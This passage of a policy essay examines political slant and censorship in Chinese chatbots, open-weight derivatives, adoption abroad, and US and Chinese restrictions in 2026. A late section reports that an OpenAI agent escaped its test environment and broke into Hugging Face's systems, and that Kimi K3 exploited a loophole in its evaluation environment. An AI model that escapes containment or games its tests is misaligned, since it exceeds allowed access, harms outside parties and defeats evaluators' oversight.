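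Foreign users may also see less of the slant. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) classed 82 of 1,200 answers in simplified Chinese as propaganda, but only one of 1,200 in English. But Reporters Without Borders got official positions from Chinese chatbots in English too.

None of these experiments measured what people believed about China before and after a Chinese model gave them a slanted answer. The effect could be smaller than in the experiments, since a short reply to a factual question may persuade less than a sustained argument. It could also be larger, because someone who has never heard of an imprisoned journalist has no opinion to defend and won't notice if the chatbot leaves out the journalist's name.

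### Which remedies would reach a built-in slant?

Thorbecke wanted companies to disclose when they tailor content in ways that could influence behaviour. She also wanted stronger data protection, clearer ways for users to opt out of data collection, and better digital literacy. She called for more research, and for companies to share it with regulators as a basis for standards or targeted rules.

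Disclosing tailoring and protecting personal data would do little about a slant that a developer has trained into a model. The model can give every user the same answer about Xinjiang, so the company has no tailoring to disclose and needs no personal data. Even when someone uses a chatbot to persuade voters, opting out of tailoring would remove only the small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. These remedies make more sense for the wearables and emotion sensors in the ASPI report, which depend on data about the user.

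A label giving the country of origin is probably not enough, judging by the experiment of Liu and colleagues, but a warning about bias may be more effective. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a study in which ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics and persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. However, warnings can make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. In this study, ChatGPT was defending the consensus of academic economists and had instructions not to invent evidence.

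Digital literacy lessons could help people deal with a slant built into a chatbot if they covered it. Thorbecke had in mind teaching people how algorithms and personalised content work and how to recognise manipulation. To catch slanted answers, people would also need to make a habit of checking replies that look ordinary.

The cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky asked in Scientific American how people could guard against, or at least detect, models designed around an anti-democratic ideology. Research and shared findings have the best chance of helping them do so. Regulators could start with question sets like Pan and Xu's and also measure what users believe afterwards. Thorbecke noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun such research. Regulators would probably have to do it without the Chinese developers' help, since Reporters Without Borders learned little from the Chinese companies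 it questioned.

Any resulting standard would have to cover what chatbots say as well as how they try to persuade users. China's rules for companion chatbots ban emotional manipulation, which is close to what Thorbecke asked for, and also require training data to reflect the core socialist values.

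## Open models, bans and competition with the United States

In *DeepSeek's Breakthroughs Are Too Big for the US to Ban*, a February 2025 column that The Edge Singapore reprinted, Thorbecke doubted that a government worried about slanted chatbots could keep them out of the country. DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January and shocked American investors.

Thorbecke began by predicting a "sweeping US crackdown". DeepSeek stored its users' data on Chinese servers, and she expected lawmakers to fear that Beijing could collect the data or use the chatbot's answers to sway opinion. TikTok already faced a ban, and Washington had just labelled the Chinese gaming company Tencent a military company. Italy, Taiwan and Texas had begun to restrict DeepSeek.

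DeepSeek had released its models' weights (the trained parameters) and a paper on how it built them, but withheld some details of the training data. Programmers anywhere could copy the models, alter them and build products on them for free. Washington could ban the app, but Thorbecke thought it would be "nearly impossible" to eliminate DeepSeek's influence, and the rest of the world would still have the technology.

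Thorbecke did not want the United States to copy "the playbook of an authoritarian regime" with a ban, though she granted that one might seem fair, since China blocks most American internet services. She thought the United States should instead study how DeepSeek's published work could help American AI, and embrace open source. She also thought Americans would gain from cheaper AI and from more competition for their own technology giants, but she saw little hope of this in the political climate.

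Her late January column on why Chinese technology keeps surprising the West helps explain this attitude. She blamed American insularity for the shock over DeepSeek and wrote that US export controls on chips had forced the company's engineers to do more with less (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). She described Chinese developers as often innovating "despite their government, not because of it", and noted that DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund. It therefore made sense that she did not treat the company as an arm of the state, though even an independent company has to pass the same political tests before it releases a chatbot in China.

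The "influence" in her February column could mean DeepSeek's engineering methods or the political effect of its answers. Her argument is strong for the methods, because engineers around the world have already read about them, but weaker for the answers. Most people don't run models on their own computers, so without the app they would use DeepSeek's model only if another company had built it into a product. DeepSeek's political influence after a ban would depend on how much of the censorship remains in copies of the model.

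### Does openness limit Beijing's control?

Thorbecke wrote that releasing models openly makes them much more transparent, "potentially assuaging fears about Beijing's control". The weights are a long list of numbers, and nobody can read in them what the company told its annotators to penalise. However, outsiders can use the released weights to run the model without the company's filter, ask it thousands of questions and retrain it. This makes control easier to detect, but someone still has to look for it and remove it.

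In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) examined what happens when foreign companies build on Chinese models. By the end of July 2025, they had found 19 open models from six Japanese companies that started from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. The companies typically continue training the Chinese model on a large amount of Japanese text.

They tested four of these models, all built on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama, from the American company Meta. The 300 questions came from a simulated test that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to accompany the official requirements. They dealt with overthrowing the state, harming China's security or image, and separatism. The researchers counted answers that contained either a stock phrase of refusal or a disclaimer such as "As an AI language model":

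| Models | Number tested | Average share of such answers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0% and 67.0% |
| Japanese, built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% and 35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0% and 21.3% |

Of the four Japanese models, two gave no such answers, a third gave them to 11 percent of the questions, and the fourth to 35.7 percent. The fourth model's rate was within the range of the nine Qwen models tested, 29.7 to 67 percent. The third model also stated that Taiwan was "an inseparable part of China", and the fourth called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". All four had received extra training on Japanese text, so the researchers could not tell why the political traits had faded in two and persisted in the others.

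These percentages are a rough measure of censorship. Some of the questions ask for help spreading false information, which a cautious model from any country might refuse, and one version of Llama refused about a fifth of the time. The researchers also asked in Chinese, while the models' customers would mostly write in Japanese. The quoted answers are better evidence, because a Japanese company would have little reason to teach its model Beijing's position on Taiwan.

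Some of the 19 models had been entered as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency. A customer could therefore use a product built on a Chinese model without realising it, and a ban on a Chinese company's app wouldn't affect that product.

The China Media Project reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek. Its summary, Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek’s Democratic Deficit*, reports that even "uncensored" versions claim that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times". This shows that slant can remain after retraining, but the summary does not report how often it does.

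Beijing may not have planned any of this. The Interim Measures don't require companies to censor weights for foreigners. Companies probably find it simplest to release the model they have already trained for the home market. ChinaFile's March 2026 *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* notes no clear sign of official concern about how easily people can strip out the censorship. Beijing would have reason to care about this if it were counting on open models to spread its views.

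### What local use and retraining remove

A downloaded copy runs without the company's filter or a connection to its servers. The same is true when an American cloud company hosts the model. Amazon offers a version of R1, and a spokesperson told ChinaFile that Amazon does not share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the developer. Local use therefore largely addresses the first fear in Thorbecke's column, that Beijing could collect users' data.

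It does less to prevent the models from swaying users' opinions. In the test on Microsoft's servers described earlier, DeepSeek V3 seldom refused sensitive prompts and much more often responded with stock praise of China. A team at the University of Southern California found a similar pattern when it asked R1 more than 600 sensitive questions. R1 gave no answer to fewer than 2 percent, but over 11 percent of the answers did not match the question or the model's own written reasoning. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, told ChinaFile that such an answer "might be pure propaganda".

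Retraining can remove more of the censorship and bias. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity introduced a version that it said was free of censorship and pro-Beijing bias. Ito and Takaguchi read the answers of the two Japanese models that never refused and confirmed that much of the political character was gone. But an altered Qwen model that no longer refused questions about the 1989 protests still used the Party's term for them, so developers have to test for slant separately from refusals.

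Thorbecke was right that openness can weaken Beijing's control, but only where a developer does this work. Openness offers little reassurance to someone who simply downloads the model or buys a product built on it.

### Censorship and adoption

When Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, many observers expected censorship to hold Chinese AI back. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, said censorship made Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT". R1 proved this wrong less than two years later, and many people outside China have since adopted Chinese models.

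It is hard to say how widely Chinese AI is used. Ito and Takaguchi counted 440 million downloads of Alibaba's 333 public models by August 2025, but one company's computers can download the same model many times. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese company Z.ai were consistently among the ten most used developers in the second half of 2025. The American investment firm a16z found that 22 of the 50 most popular generative AI phone apps were Chinese, and that 19 of those had most of their users abroad. The count includes every kind of generative AI app, so many of these apps may rarely get political questions.

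Estimates of Chinese AI use among American businesses vary widely. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, told The Economist that 80 percent of the startups that approached his firm were using a Chinese open model. Ramp, a financial services company with more than 50,000 American business customers, estimated that 0.1 percent of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. The two figures could both be true, because a company that runs a free download wouldn't show up as a subscriber, and startups looking for investment are not typical businesses.

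According to ChinaFile, these models are popular because most customers don't need them to discuss politics. Carl Franzen of the technology site VentureBeat gave the example of a shop's chatbot, which has to answer questions like "Where is my order?" For such uses, price and quality matter more. Ramp's economist said some companies tried DeepSeek and then switched to cheap, capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cooper (2026) reported in Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* that by July 2026, American companies were increasingly turning to Chinese models to save money.

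Adoption might have been even higher without censorship, since schools, publishers and governments have more reason than online shops to care about it. But customers clearly tolerate it, so companies can expect to lose little business abroad by leaving a slant in. A business choosing a model for customer service is also unlikely to check how it answers questions about Tiananmen.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

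Only part of the sweeping crackdown that Thorbecke predicted had come by the autumn of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June a panel of US government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

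A month later, the success of Moonshot's Kimi model revived the debate. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports, citing Axios, that officials were considering procurement limits, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. On 15 October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had still not put the Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List.

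Five days later, the government published a Department of Homeland Security order against DeepSeek, dated 24 July. The official notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, though they can request exceptions. The order does not apply to their national security systems. The department did not specify the threats behind its decision, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), so it is unclear whether slanted answers played any part.

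The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it goes further than the app ban that Thorbecke had in mind. A government can restrict other companies' products that use open weights, at least when it is the customer. Experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) thought that software firms and cloud providers might avoid the models too. But agencies will have to find out what each product is built on, which could be difficult, judging by the Japanese "domestic" models. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so agencies are still free to use Qwen or Kimi. Thorbecke's claim that a ban cannot eliminate DeepSeek's influence still holds, although this ban could reduce it considerably.

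Washington has also tried to slow the development of new Chinese models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US government and American AI companies have tightened Chinese developers' access to advanced chips and to the output of American models. These restrictions do not affect model weights that are already public. There is also reason for caution about their effect on new models, since Thorbecke argued in a January 2025 column that earlier chip controls had pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient.

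Beijing was meanwhile considering its own restrictions. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October they proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models.

*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces under the proposal. The controls would apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or deploys it on servers abroad. The account also announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license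 them overseas.

In Thorbecke's column, Washington can block an app but cannot recall the model's weights. Beijing's proposal would do the reverse, leaving the apps alone and giving the state a say over which weights leave the country. Models that are already public will stay public, but the supply of new ones, which Thorbecke took for granted, would depend partly on official approval. If Beijing refused that approval, foreigners who wanted the newest Chinese models would have to use the companies' own services. They would then face the application filter as well as any censorship in the model, and would send their data to the company.

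### Do China's rules cover rogue AI?

In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke turned from chatbots to agents, AI systems that can act on their own. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She expected similar trouble from China, where companies were investing heavily in agents. DeepSeek had warned in a paper that agents' behaviour could be "untrustworthy", and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in the closed environment where an American security firm was testing it.

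Near the end, Thorbecke wrote that China "has burdensome regulations in place surrounding AI", so American lawmakers could no longer use China as an excuse for inaction. The excuse is that if American companies slow down, China will build the most powerful systems first. She did not name the regulations.

Beijing's content rules burden Chinese developers. But a sceptical lawmaker could argue that complying with the rules slows down public chatbots but has little effect on the race to build better agents.

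The content rules do very little to protect against the dangers in Thorbecke's column. The release tests don't check whether an AI system could escape human control, and the Interim Measures don't apply until a company offers its model to the public. OpenAI's agent escaped during an evaluation, and a Chinese company could have the same accident before these rules applied to its system.

Thorbecke had made much the same distinction three weeks earlier in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), where she wrote that China's earlier regulation "emphasized political controls". Citing the research group Concordia AI, she added that attention had since shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Chinese researchers were publishing many more papers on the risks of advanced AI, but only five of China's ten leading developers had reported any safety test results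 alongside a release in the past year. She urged Beijing to demand more of them. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which she cited in October, covers the danger of losing control, but she described it as a policy document and mentioned no duties it places on companies.

CAC officials already test chatbots before release and can shut services down, so they could add tests for dangerous behaviour to the same process.

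Thorbecke's case for American action doesn't depend on how good China's rules are. An American company's agent caused the incident that worried her most, and Congress can regulate that company whatever Beijing does. In another September column, she wrote that policymakers should demand "maximum transparency on the risks they're seeing now". China's content rules are a poor model for that kind of transparency, because developers submit their test materials to the regulator and don't have to publish them.

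She wanted the same openness between the two governments. In her column on a safety deal, she argued that each side should learn what the other fears and how it is responding, even if they don't trust each other, and that they should keep these talks separate from trade disputes. That will be difficult. At the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

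McGuire takes a harder line in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure on export controls". Thorbecke would object that Chinese officials already suspect that AI safety is a pretext for holding their country back, and that such pressure would seem to prove them right. The DeepSeek order may have had that effect. In *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". Xi had made nearly the same complaint in July. Washington can't easily rebut this without naming the threats it acted on.

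Trump and Xi agreed at their summit on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke pointed out in October that such a channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that Beijing had declined the Pentagon's call during the spy-balloon crisis of 2023. She thought companies and researchers would achieve more by sharing information directly. Researchers abroad can start without anyone's agreement by downloading open-weight models and testing them.
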